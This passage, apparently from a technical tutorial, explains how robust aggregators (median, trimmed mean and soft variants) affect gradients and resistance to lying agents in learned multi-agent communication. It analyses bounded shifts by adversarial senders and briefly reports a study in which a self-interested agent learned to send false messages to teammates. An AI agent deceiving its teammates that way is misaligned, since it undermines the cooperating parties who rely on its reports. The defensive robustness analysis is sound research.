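# Training communicating agents end to end through median and trimmed-mean layers

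## How agents learn to communicate and how a median combines their messages

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learning programs, called agents, act in one environment and improve by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In a cooperative team, all agents share the reward. Each agent usually sees only part of the situation. For example, a simulated car at a junction may observe only the cells next to it. Agents can make up for this by telling each other what they see, and since 2016 researchers have often had them learn what to communicate during training. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of this in which each agent compresses its own history of observations into a vector, broadcasts it, and chooses its action taking into account the vectors it receives.

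*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) divides a communicating agent into three functions. The message encoder turns an observation into the vector that the agent sends. The aggregator combines the incoming vectors into one. The policy picks an action from the agent's own observation and the combined vector. Most of what follows concerns the aggregator and how changing it affects the encoders.

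### How the training signal reaches the sender

Two papers from 2016 showed how a sender can learn from what a receiver does with its message. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two methods. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is one more action. The sender picks a symbol from a list and learns whether it was a good choice only from the reward the team earns later. This reward is a poor training signal because a useful message brings no reward unless the receiver already interprets it correctly, and when the receiver doesn't, the sender learns to stop sending it.

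In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), a message during training is a vector of real numbers that passes directly from the output of one agent's network into the input of another's. Backpropagation, which computes how a small change in each number inside a network would change the network's error, can therefore continue through the receiver into the sender. This gives the sender a gradient, the direction and size of correction, for every entry of its message. DIAL also prepares the agents for a channel that carries only bits. During training it adds noise to each entry and squashes the result to between 0 and 1; in use, an agent sends 1 if the raw number is positive and 0 otherwise. Training needs central access to every agent's network, but the agents run separately afterwards.

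CommNet, the model that Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, proposed, handles many senders at once. An encoder turns the observation of agent $j$ into a hidden vector $h_j$, and each agent receives the average of the others' hidden vectors:

$$c_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}h_{j'}$$

where $J$ is the number of agents. A further network merges $c_j$ with $h_j$, the exchange can repeat, and a decoder turns the result into probabilities over actions. In one test game, five agents out of a pool of 500 each had to pull a different lever, knowing only their own identity number. Agents without communication covered 59% of the levers. CommNet agents covered 94% when they learned from reward, and 99% when they learned from worked solutions. In a traffic game, where each car saw only a 3 × 3 patch of the grid, communication cut the share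 of runs with a collision from 20.6% to 2.2% for the simplest network.

The path of the training signal is an application of the chain rule. Let $z_i$ be the message of sender $i$, $a$ the aggregator's output, $L$ the receiver's loss, and $\theta$ the weights of an encoder that all $n$ senders share. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial\theta}$$

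From left to right, the factors give the effect of the combined message on the loss, the effect of one sender's message on the combined message, and the effect of the encoder's weights on that sender's message. The loss comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. In DIAL, it is the error in the receiver's prediction of future reward. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a variant of DIAL with separate networks for acting and for messaging, in which the gradient runs from the receiver's action network to the message network of every agent that sent it a message.

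The middle factor comes from the aggregator alone. For an average, it equals $1/n$ for every sender, whatever its message, so all encoders get the same correction at their output and each applies it to its own observation. With a median, most senders get a gradient of zero in any one coordinate.

Language-model agents have recently begun to exchange hidden states too. Several 2025 papers passed cached internal states between models. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, then built a team of agents that reason and communicate through such states and turn only the final answer into text. Their system involves no training, so the agents don't learn what to send.

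### Why receivers average

Averaging suits a receiver because the output has the same size however many teammates send messages, the order of the senders makes no difference, and dividing by their number keeps the scale steady as agents come and go. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, list systems that instead concatenate messages, feed them through a recurrent network, or weight them by attention, a learned score of how relevant each message is to the receiver. By the count of Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attention and graph methods are now slightly more common than the rest. But attention is still a weighted average, so any sender with nonzero weight can shift the output by sending extreme values, limited only by the range its messages can take.

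A plain average can also outperform attention. In *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023), Vanneste, Somers and colleagues gave each agent a label and asked it how many teammates had the same one. With three agents and 24 possible labels, the team that averaged its messages earned 0.993 of the maximum reward, and the team that used attention earned 0.847. With eight agents and three labels, the scores were 0.930 and 0.858.

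More telling is how the averaging team managed it. In a small version of the game, with eight labels and messages of four numbers, the encoders used only two of the numbers. Across the labels one followed a roughly exponential curve and the other a roughly logarithmic one. This placed the midpoint of nearly every pair of messages at a different spot, so the receiver could tell from the average which two labels had gone into it. Training had fitted the messages to the aggregator. (Each receiver there had just two incoming messages, and the usual median of two numbers is their average, so this particular code says nothing about how a median would differ.)

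### Liars

If an agent steers by the average of the GPS coordinates its teammates send, one attacker can move that average at will by sending an extreme coordinate, as Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) note in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*. When messages are learned, the receiver can't easily spot a false one because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the vectors are opaque and the policy uses them directly. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, attacked teams that share the internal features of their networks. They found that one message that looked no different from an honest one could badly degrade performance, though the effect weakened as the number of honest agents grew. Teammates can also send false messages without an outside attacker. In the experiments of *The Emergence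 of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a self-interested agent learned to do this when agents competed for a resource, while the cooperative agents' messages stayed truthful.

The threat model for the rest of the discussion follows Sun and colleagues. All agents are honest during training, and liars appear only afterwards. A liar may replace its message with any vector, and the receiver doesn't know who is lying. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adds the usual assumptions that such "Byzantine" participants may know the whole system and may collude. The only limit is that fewer than half of the $n$ messages a receiver gets may be false.

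Sun and colleagues defend that limit by arguing that taking over each channel takes effort and that an attack on most of the team would draw attention. This is reasonable for radio links that an attacker must break one by one, but less so for a fleet of identical agents, where one software flaw may let an attacker take over all of them.

### Median, trimmed mean and breakdown point

Both robust aggregators work on one coordinate at a time. Take the $n$ values that the senders put in a given coordinate and sort them, so that $x_{(1)}\le x_{(2)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$. The coordinate-wise median is the middle value:

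$$\mathrm{med}(x)=x_{((n+1)/2)}\qquad\text{for odd } n$$

For even $n$ the usual convention averages the two middle values, while some papers, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) among them, take $x_{(\lceil n/2\rceil)}$, the lower of the two. The trimmed mean drops the $b$ smallest and the $b$ largest values, with $b$ below $n/2$, and averages the rest:

$$\mathrm{tm}_b(x)=\frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b}x_{(i)}$$

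With $b=0$ this is the ordinary mean, and with odd $n$ and $b=(n-1)/2$ it is the median. Because each coordinate is sorted separately, the result can be a vector that no agent sent. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (0, 0), (1, 3) and (3, 1) is (1, 1).

As a running example, suppose five teammates each send one number: 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0. The mean is 1.28, the median is 1.1, and the trimmed mean with $b=1$ is (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.4)/3, or about 1.17. If the last sender falsely reports 100, the mean jumps to 20.88. The median and the trimmed mean stay the same, because that sender's value was already the largest and neither aggregator depends on the size of the largest value.

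Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that must be corrupted to move the output without limit. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* (Zuo, 2006) gives it as $1/n$ for the mean, $(b+1)/n$ for the trimmed mean, and $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$ for the median, where the brackets mean rounding down. With five messages and $b = 1$, these correspond to one, two and three corrupted senders. The trimmed mean is therefore resistant only if $b$ is at least the number of corrupted senders, while the median only requires that a majority be honest.

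These conditions are enough to keep the output within the range of the honest messages. Suppose there are at most $b$ liars and one liar's value survives the trimming. At most $b-1$ liars remain to fill the $b$ places cut from the top, so at least one honest value was cut there, and the surviving lie is no larger than that value. The same argument applies at the bottom. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) explains its own trimmed mean this way, for agents that exchange model parameters instead of learned messages. For the median, an honest majority guarantees at least one honest value at or above the middle and at least one at or below it. The width of the honest range in a given coordinate is the honest spread, and it caps the error that liars can cause. Where the honest senders all agree, the cap is zero. *Topology-Independent Robustness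 of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that if every honest input is the same vector, the trimmed mean returns that vector.

A corrupted message can therefore still shift the median, but only by a bounded amount. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, find the ordinary breakdown point too coarse for this reason. They define the $m$-sensitivity, the largest shift that $m$ corrupted inputs can cause in a given data set. The fourth column below shows this shift for the five messages, calculated by hand. The median moves most when a sender at the low end lies. If the teammate with 0.9 reports 100, the median becomes 1.4.

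| Aggregator | All honest | Last sender reports 100 | Largest shift one liar can cause | Liars needed for unlimited shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.28 | 20.88 | unlimited | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, $b=1$ | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 3 |

Two lying agents could push the median to 2.0, a large shift of 0.9, even though the median has not formally broken down.

The median also has less advantage over the mean when messages have a fixed range, as many learned messages do. DIAL squashes its training messages to between 0 and 1, so if the receiver enforces that range, one liar among five can move the mean by at most 0.2. The median can move further. If the honest values are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and one of the low senders reports 1 instead, the median rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the mean rises by only 0.18. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*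 (2020) similarly cautions that breakdown points describe unbounded attacks, while the attacks on its networks are bounded. A median is worth using when honest messages lie close together compared with what a liar can send, which depends on the encoders.

### What a median in training might change

Robust aggregation in the loop means using the median or trimmed mean during training, so that the encoders learn through it. Communication strategies that work with an average may not work with these aggregators. In CommNet's traffic game, most of the communication vectors were close to zero, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that agents kept quiet because, on a shared channel, "if everyone talks at the same time, no-one can understand". The median of such messages would also be close to zero, so a report from a single car would be lost. Training through the median might push the senders towards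 a redundant code, in which several of them carry the same information, or it might leave them with too little gradient to learn one.

Using a median may also reduce clean return, the reward that the team earns when every teammate is honest. As Zuo notes, the mean is the most efficient estimator for normally distributed data and the median is not; in large samples the median's variance is about 1.57 times as great. But that figure assumes that senders report the same quantity with independent noise, which may not hold for a team whose encoders have adapted to the median.

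An experiment that trained one team's message encoders through a median and another's through an average would settle either question, but nobody appears to have published one. Sun and colleagues come close. They train agents to act on small random subsets of the messages, and in deployment each agent takes the median of the actions its policy chooses for different subsets. Because this median is applied to the policy's outputs, and only after training, no encoder learns through it. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) is closer in mechanism. It uses a softened median in the step where each node of a graph neural network combines its neighbours' vectors, but those nodes are part of a data set and don't take actions or earn a team reward.

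## What gradient reaches each sender through a hard median or trimmed mean

In the chain rule above, the aggregator enters through one factor, $\partial a/\partial z_i$, the effect of one sender's message on the combined message. To find it for the median, take a single coordinate in which no two values are equal, and let one sender change its value by too little to alter the ranking. If that sender holds the middle rank, the median changes by exactly the same amount. If it holds any other rank, the median stays put. For the trimmed mean, a small change by any of the $n-2b$ senders that survive the trimming moves the output by $1/(n-2b)$ of that change, and a small change by a trimmed sender does nothing. With $r_i$ for the rank of sender $i$, counted from the smallest value, and an odd $n$ for the median, this gives

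$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{med}}{\partial x_i}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r_i=\frac{n+1}{2}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{tm}_b}{\partial x_i}=\begin{cases}\frac{1}{n-2b} & \text{if } b<r_i\le n-b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The mean gives every sender $1/n$ regardless of rank.

For each aggregator these shares add up to one, because if all senders raise their values by the same amount, the output rises by that amount too. So all three pass on the same total gradient and differ only in how they divide it. For the five messages of the running example, the shares are:

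| Sender's value | Mean | Trimmed mean, $b=1$ | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |

Each message is a vector of length $d$, and the layer ranks the senders separately in each coordinate. The derivative of the output with respect to one sender's message is therefore a $d \times d$ diagonal matrix with that sender's shares on the diagonal. A sender can have a share of 0 in one coordinate and 1 in another.

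### Why bounded influence costs gradient

With four of the five senders fixed, the median rises one for one with the remaining sender's value while that value lies between the two middle values of the other four, and is constant outside that interval. For the sender at 0.9, the others sent 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0, so the interval runs from 1.1 to 1.4. The trimmed mean rises with a slope of 1/3 between 1.0 and 2.0 and is constant outside that interval. Across these intervals, the median rises by 0.30 and the trimmed mean by 0.33, which are the largest shifts that the earlier table gave for one liar.

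The flat region that keeps a lying sender from moving the output also gives an honest sender with the same value no gradient. Any aggregator whose output stays bounded as one input goes to infinity has this problem to some degree, because its average slope over that input's range must fall toward zero as the range grows. An honest sender far enough out therefore gets almost no gradient. The designer can choose only how far out the flat region begins and how abruptly.

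### An exact gradient that jumps

Backpropagation through a hard median or trimmed mean gives the exact gradient almost everywhere, because both are built from sorted values. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes sorting, which returns the values in order, from ranking, which returns each value's position. Sorting is continuous and piecewise linear, so its derivative is well defined wherever no values tie. Backpropagation can't use the derivatives of ranking, which are zero or undefined because positions are whole numbers.

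The gradient can switch abruptly from one sender to another. Suppose five senders start at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0, each with its own encoder and free to set its value, and the receiver would do best with a combined value of 1.6. Through a median, training at first raises only the sender at 1.1. Once that sender passes 1.4, its neighbour holds the middle rank and receives the whole gradient instead. The two then rise in turns until both are at about 1.6. The median moves smoothly from 1.1 to 1.6 throughout, and the other three senders never move. A mean would have raised all five senders by 0.32, and a trimmed mean with $b=1$ would have raised the middle three by 0.43.

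The mean, trimmed mean and median in the example also differ in how far one gradient step moves the output. Each sender moves in proportion to its share, so the output moves in proportion to the sum of the squared shares, which is 1/5 for the mean, 1/3 for the trimmed mean and 1 for the median. At the same learning rate, a median's output moves five times as far per step as a mean's, at least until a rank swap cuts the step short. A learning rate tuned on a team trained with a mean may be too high for a median. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by its own recent size, remove part of this difference.

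The gradient jumps themselves probably do little harm. Training minimises the average loss over many situations. Ranks swap at different encoder weights in each situation, so the average loss is much smoother than the loss in any single one.

### Sparse gradients and noisy gradients

The median picks one sender per coordinate. With $n$ senders and messages of $d$ numbers, each sender gets a gradient in about $d/n$ coordinates if all are equally likely to hold the middle rank. For five senders and 64 numbers, that is about 13 coordinates. If the rankings in different coordinates are also independent, the chance that a sender gets no gradient in a given situation is $(1-1/n)^d$, which is less than one in a million here but 41% for messages of only four numbers. The rankings may not be independent, however. If every coordinate tracks the same thing, such as the distance to an obstacle, the same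 sender holds the middle rank in all of them and gets the whole gradient, while the others get none.

A sparse gradient can still be right on average. If each sender is equally likely to be in the middle, and the ranking is independent of the correction that the sender would have received, its expected share is $1/n$, exactly as with the mean. The cost is noise. Let $u_i=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial\theta}$ be the gradient that sender $i$ would contribute to one weight of a shared encoder if its share were 1, and let $w_i$ be its actual share. The gradient for that weight is $\sum_i w_i u_i$. If the $u_i$ all have the same mean and the same variance $\sigma^2$, and are independent of one another and of the ranking, then

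$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_iu_i\Big)=\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2=\begin{cases}\sigma^2/n & \text{mean}\\ \sigma^2/(n-2b) & \text{trimmed mean}\\ \sigma^2 & \text{median}\end{cases}$$

The variance is thus $n$ times the mean's for the median and $n/(n-2b)$ times for the trimmed mean, or 5 and 5/3 in the example. A median-trained team would need five times as many samples per update to match the mean's noise level. These factors come from a hand calculation and depend on its assumptions, and nobody has measured them on an agent team.

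In practice the penalty is often smaller. The senders' contributions are rarely independent, since they share the factor $\partial L/\partial a$ and agents often see overlapping parts of the same scene. If each pair of contributions has correlation $\rho$, the median's factor drops from $n$ to $1/(\rho+(1-\rho)/n)$, which for five senders and $\rho=0.5$ is 1.7. Most encoder weights also affect many coordinates at once, and the median then samples several senders where a single coordinate would have sampled one. Suppose a sender's contributions through any two coordinates have correlation $q$, while different senders and the rankings in different coordinates are independent. The factor becomes

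$$\frac{n+(d-1)q}{1+(d-1)q}$$

With $n=5$, $d=64$ and $q=0.1$, this is about 1.5. The factor is 5 again if one sender has the median value in every coordinate.

The assumption most likely to fail is that a sender's rank is independent of what it reports. A message is a function of an observation, so unusual observations tend to produce extreme values. Suppose a coordinate is high when a car sees another car ahead and low otherwise. If only one of five cars sees something, its value ranks at the top and its share is 0, so the encoder gets no correction for how it reports the event. A mean would have passed on 1/5. A car reporting the event holds the middle rank only when at least three of the five see it. The gradient is correct, because the receiver's input doesn't depend on the lone report, but its expected value differs from that of the gradient through a mean, and more samples won't close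 the gap.

### Senders that stay trimmed

A worse case is a sender whose value is extreme in every situation. Suppose one agent's encoder adds a constant 5 to an otherwise useful signal, while its teammates send values between 0 and 2. A very small change to that agent's value doesn't change the median, so its gradient is exactly zero and its encoder stays the same. Removing the constant would bring the signal into the range where it can affect the median, and the team might earn more reward, but the gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. Similarly, a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for any negative input, stops learning if its input is always negative.

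Separate encoders start from different random weights, so their outputs are likely to differ by constant offsets. These offsets don't necessarily block a sender entirely, because it may be extreme in one coordinate and central in another. But if the offsets are larger than the variation caused by observations, the same sender always holds the middle rank in a given coordinate, and that coordinate carries only that sender's values.

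Even with several receivers, a hard median can leave most senders without a gradient in a given coordinate. In a team of six where everyone broadcasts to everyone else, each agent takes the median of five messages. If all six values in a coordinate are sorted, a receiver whose own value is among the lowest three gets the fourth value as its median, and a receiver whose value is among the highest three gets the third. Only the two agents that sent those values receive any gradient in that coordinate.

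A sender whose value the median or trimmed mean excludes can start getting gradient through it if its teammates' values drift towards its own, or if something other than the combined message trains its encoder. In CommNet, an agent's hidden vector also feeds into its own next layer, so its encoder always gets some gradient from its own decisions. That gradient improves the vector for the agent's own use and moves it towards the middle of the team only by chance.

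Two quantities in the training logs show when a sender is receiving little or no gradient. The first is selection frequency, the share of cases in which the aggregator picks or keeps that sender's value, measured separately for each coordinate. PyTorch's *torch.median* returns the position of the chosen value along with the value, so logging selection frequency adds almost no overhead. If five senders are equally likely to hold each rank, the median should select each about 20% of the time, and a trimmed mean with $b=1$ should keep each about 60% of the time. The second is the norm of the gradient at each sender's message. It has to be measured at the message because a shared encoder's weights receive a normal gradient even when one sender contributes nothing to it.

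If the gradient arriving at the combined message has norm $G$ and is similar in size across coordinates, a typical sender among five receives a gradient of norm 0.20 $G$ through a mean, 0.26 $G$ through a trimmed mean and 0.45 $G$ through a median. A sender training normally through a median therefore has a larger gradient than one training through a mean. If both selection frequency and gradient norm stay at zero over many batches, the sender is permanently trimmed. If the selection frequency is normal but the gradient norm is near zero, the problem is elsewhere, usually in a receiver that has learned to ignore the sender's messages.

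The most effective remedy is to share one encoder among all agents. Any gradient that reaches one sender then updates the weights they all use, and no agent can develop a constant offset through separate weights. An agent can still develop one if the encoder receives its identity as an input, and sharing doesn't help with rare observations that always produce extreme values. Larger batches reduce noise and help a sender that the median selects occasionally, but not one that it never selects. Adding noise to the messages, as DIAL does for other reasons, would change the order of senders with similar values and occasionally give a gradient to those just outside the middle. A smooth substitute, such as the Soft Medoid of *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, gives every message some weight, though the weight is close to zero for distant messages.

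### Hard medians in graph networks

Networks that contain hard medians can be trained. Ruiz, Gama and colleagues did this with graph neural networks in *Median Activation Functions for Graph Neural Networks* (2018). In these networks, each node of a graph holds numbers, and each layer mixes the numbers of neighbouring nodes, then normally applies a simple function, such as a ReLU, to each node separately. Ruiz and colleagues replaced that function with a weighted sum of the node's own value and the median over its neighbourhood, and trained the weights together with the rest of the network.

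One task was to identify which account had started a simulated rumour, given how far it had spread. On a Twitter graph of 237 accounts with ten possible sources, the network with medians over direct neighbours was right 97.6% of the time, and the one with ReLUs 62.1%. On a Facebook graph of 234 accounts with five possible sources, the figures were 79.3% and 70.3%. Adding medians over neighbours two steps away raised the median network's accuracy to 99.2% on the Twitter graph and 79.8% on the Facebook graph. The median layers added only two or three parameters to the original 160.

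*Invariance-Preserving Localized Activation Functions for Graph Neural Networks* (2019), the follow-up by Ruiz, Gama and colleagues, shows that the derivative of the median step is a matrix of zeros and ones. Each row belongs to one node and has a single 1, in the column of the neighbour that supplied the median. This is the result derived above, with nodes in place of agents. The derivative of the maximum has the same form, with the 1 in the column of the neighbour with the largest value. Most of the extra computation comes from sorting in the forward pass, since the backward pass only sends each gradient to a position that is already known.

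Ruiz and colleagues also trained on random graphs whose nodes averaged about 39 neighbours, so each median passed its gradient to roughly one node in forty. Networks with medians over direct neighbours still beat those with ReLUs by at least 6.5 percentage points. In a similar test with 20 possible sources, the training and validation losses showed no overfitting, and the median network's validation loss was comparable to that of the other networks.

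These results are encouraging for agent teams, but two features of the design protect the networks from the worst failure. The weighted sum includes each node's own value, so every node has a gradient path that bypasses the medians. All nodes also share the same filters, the trained weights that do the mixing, so a gradient through any node trains the weights that every node uses. A team with a separate encoder for each agent and no path around the median has neither protection. The comparison was also between medians and ReLUs, and both networks averaged over neighbours, so it can't show what a team would gain or lose by switching from a mean to a median.

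### Even numbers and ties in software

In a team of five where everyone hears everyone else, each agent receives four messages, so the median depends on how the library handles an even number of values. PyTorch returns the lower of the two middle values, though its quantile function can average them. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.nn.aggr.MedianAggregation*, for graph networks, also returns the lower value. JAX and NumPy average the two. PaddlePaddle's *median* can return either the lower value or the average, and usually defaults to the average. Ruiz and colleagues used the upper value in their graph networks.

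For the messages 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, the lower, averaging and upper conventions give medians of 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1. The lower and upper conventions pass the whole gradient to one sender, while averaging passes half to each of two. By the variance formula, averaging halves the noise, so with four senders the median's factor is 2 instead of 4. Averaging is also symmetric, whereas a receiver trained on the lower value adapts to inputs slightly below the centre. Moving a trained team to a library with another convention would shift every combined message.

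A program can build the trimmed mean from a library's ordinary sorting function, without special code. The derivative rules in PyTorch's source code send the gradient of each sorted value back to the position it came from, so the trimmed senders get zero and the others each get $1/(n-2b)$.

Learned messages can tie exactly, although arbitrary real numbers almost never do. An encoder that ends in a ReLU produces many exact zeros, and two agents with the same observation and a shared encoder send identical vectors. When a receiver uses PyTorch to take the median along one dimension, the whole gradient goes to one of the tied senders. Which one depends on the hardware, and the documentation warns users not to expect deterministic gradients, so selection frequencies are unreliable when ties are common. When PyTorch takes the median of all numbers in an array at once, it splits the gradient evenly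 among the tied values. An earlier version gave the whole gradient to the first tied value, but a change titled *Evenly distribute output grad into all matching inputs for min/max/median* replaced that rule.

According to a comment in PyTorch's source code, the single-sender rule is "in theory incorrect" when the tied values extend to both sides of the middle, because the true gradient there is essentially zero. If the messages are 0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 2.0 and one of the three tied senders moves slightly, the median stays at 1.1, so each sender's own derivative is zero. But if all three move together, the median moves with them, so the function has no ordinary gradient at this point. Any weighted average of the derivatives for the possible orderings is then a valid choice, as Blondel and colleagues note for sorting, and PyTorch's rule is one such average.

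When a majority of the senders agree exactly, passing the gradient to one of the tied senders is better for a team than setting it to zero, which would stop the encoders from learning through the median. With a shared encoder and identical observations, it doesn't matter which tied sender receives the gradient, because the effect on the weights is the same.

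## Choosing a smooth substitute for the median

A smooth substitute for the median should pass a useful gradient to more than one sender during training and still limit a lying sender's influence on the output after deployment. Most published substitutes come from work on sorting and ranking, where no input is deliberately false, and several of them don't limit that influence.

Every substitute has a temperature, written $T$ here and τ, ε or α in some papers. As $T$ falls to zero, the output approaches the hard median, and as $T$ rises, the output usually approaches the mean. Temperature scales differ between methods, so $T=1$ can be soft in one and fairly hard in another. The figures for the running example (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0) and the conclusions about liars come from hand calculations unless the text credits a paper.

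### Relaxed sorting with a softmax

Sorting $n$ values is the same as multiplying them by a matrix of zeros and ones. Each row has a single 1, which picks the value for that position, and the middle row picks the median. Relaxed sorting replaces the single 1 with positive weights that add up to one and are largest for the correct value. These weights usually come from a softmax, which turns scores $u_j$ into weights proportional to $e^{u_j}$.

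Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, built a method called NeuralSort this way. Let $D_j=\sum_k|x_j-x_k|$ be the summed distance from message $j$ to all the others. Counting from the smallest value, the weights for position $i$ are

$$w^{(i)}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(2i-n-1)\,x-D}{T}\right)$$

For an odd number of messages, the first term is zero in the middle position, which leaves $\mathrm{softmax}(-D/T)$. The median has the smallest summed distance to the other values, so it gets the largest weight.

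SoftSort, which Prillo and Eisenschlos (2020), in *SoftSort*, proposed as a simpler alternative, first sorts the values in the ordinary way. It then weights each message by its distance to the value in the desired position:

$$w^{(i)}_j\propto\exp\left(-\frac{|x_{(i)}-x_j|}{T}\right)$$

Prillo and Eisenschlos also tried squared distances and found absolute ones slightly better. With either method, averaging the weights for positions $b+1$ to $n-b$ gives a soft trimmed mean.

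### Soft Medoid and Soft Median

Work on graph networks produced two more substitutes, this time with attackers in mind. The medoid of a set of vectors is the member with the smallest summed distance to the rest. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* softens it into a weighted average, the Soft Medoid:

$$a=\sum_{i=1}^n s_i z_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j\lVert z_j-z_i\rVert\right)}{\sum_q\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j\lVert z_j-z_q\rVert\right)}$$

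If each message is a single number, the norm is an absolute value and the exponent is $-D_i/T$, so the Soft Medoid is exactly the middle row of NeuralSort. With an even number of messages, the two middle values have equal summed distances, so the Soft Medoid averages them at low temperature.

In the running example, the summed distances are 1.9, 1.6, 1.5, 1.8 and 3.6. At $T=1$ the weights are 0.19, 0.26, 0.29, 0.22 and 0.04, and the output is about 1.13. If the last sender lies and reports 100, its summed distance grows to 395.6, while the other four each grow by 98. The last sender's weight is then practically zero, and the output is about 1.10.

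The Soft Median of *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* measures distance to the coordinate-wise median $\bar z$ instead of to every other message:

$$s=\mathrm{softmax}\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert}{T\sqrt d}\right)$$

In one dimension this is the middle row of SoftSort. At $T=1$ it gives 1.19 for the honest messages and 1.09 when the last sender reports 100.

For longer messages, the Soft Medoid and Soft Median no longer resemble relaxed sorting. NeuralSort and SoftSort work on each coordinate separately, so a sender can have little weight in one coordinate and a lot in another. The Soft Medoid and Soft Median give each sender a single weight for its whole message, so a sender with one odd coordinate loses influence, and gradient, in all of them. However, their output is always a weighted average of messages that agents sent, which a coordinate-wise median need not be.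 Distances between vectors also grow with the number of coordinates, $d$. The Soft Median corrects for this by dividing by $\sqrt d$, but the Soft Medoid doesn't, so a temperature that works for messages of four numbers will be too low for messages of 64.

### A test for boundedness

A smooth substitute keeps the median's protection only if its output stays bounded when one message goes to infinity and the temperature is held fixed. One can test this by replacing one honest message with 10, then 100, then 1,000. The test is worth repeating with as many lying agents as the team is supposed to tolerate, with their messages at different distances from the honest ones, because some designs withstand one liar but fail against two.

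A liar's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its distance. If the weight decays exponentially, this product is $p\,e^{-p/T}$ for a lie at distance $p$. It peaks at $T/e$, about $0.37T$, when $p=T$ and then falls toward zero. A weight that decayed only as $1/p$ would leave a constant shift, and a slower decay would give the liar unlimited influence.

The one-dimensional Soft Median is robust to any minority of liars. The message at the median has an unnormalised weight of 1, so every other message adds at most $T/e$ to the gap between the output and the hard median. The gap therefore can't exceed $(n-1)T/e$, or about $1.5T$ for five messages, whatever the liars send.

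*Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* gives a similar argument for the Soft Medoid. Suppose all honest messages are identical and $m$ liars all send the same vector at distance $p$. Each honest message then has a summed distance of $mp$, and each lie has one of $(n-m)p$. The ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{s_{\text{lie}}}{s_{\text{honest}}}=\exp\left(-\frac{(n-2m)\,p}{T}\right)$$

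If the liars are a minority, the lie's weight falls exponentially while the lie grows only linearly, so its contribution vanishes. The full proof does not assume that the honest messages agree. It requires only that the output grow more slowly than $p$, which even a crude approximation to the medoid can satisfy. At every finite temperature, the breakdown point is the same as the hard median's. The Soft Median has the same guarantee.

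The guarantee is the same at every temperature, but the temperature can be chosen by how far a liar can shift the output. If four honest senders agree and the fifth lies, the lie that shifts a Soft Medoid most is only $0.36T$ away from their value, and it moves the output by $0.028T$. Larger lies move it less. In the running example at $T=1$, the worst case is the sender with 1.0 reporting 2.0, the same value as the most extreme honest teammate. This moves the output by 0.34, slightly more than the 0.30 that one liar can achieve against the hard median. An evaluation that tries only very large lies will therefore make the Soft Medoid look safer than it is.

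NeuralSort's other rows also stay bounded, each against as many liars as the same position in a hard sort. Position $i$ from either end stays bounded against $i-1$ liars, so a soft trimmed mean built from positions $b+1$ to $n-b$ tolerates $b$ liars.

### LapSum and a soft trimmed mean

LapSum, from Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *LapSum*, replaces counting with soft counting. Exactly half of the messages lie on each side of a hard median, if the median itself counts as half on each side. LapSum replaces the yes-or-no question of whether message $x_i$ lies below a point $m$ with a number between 0 and 1, $F((m-x_i)/T)$. Here $F$ is the cumulative Laplace distribution, an S-shaped curve with exponential tails:

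$$F(u)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12e^{u}&u\le0\\1-\tfrac12e^{-u}&u>0\end{cases}$$

The soft median is the point $m$ at which the soft count reaches half the team:

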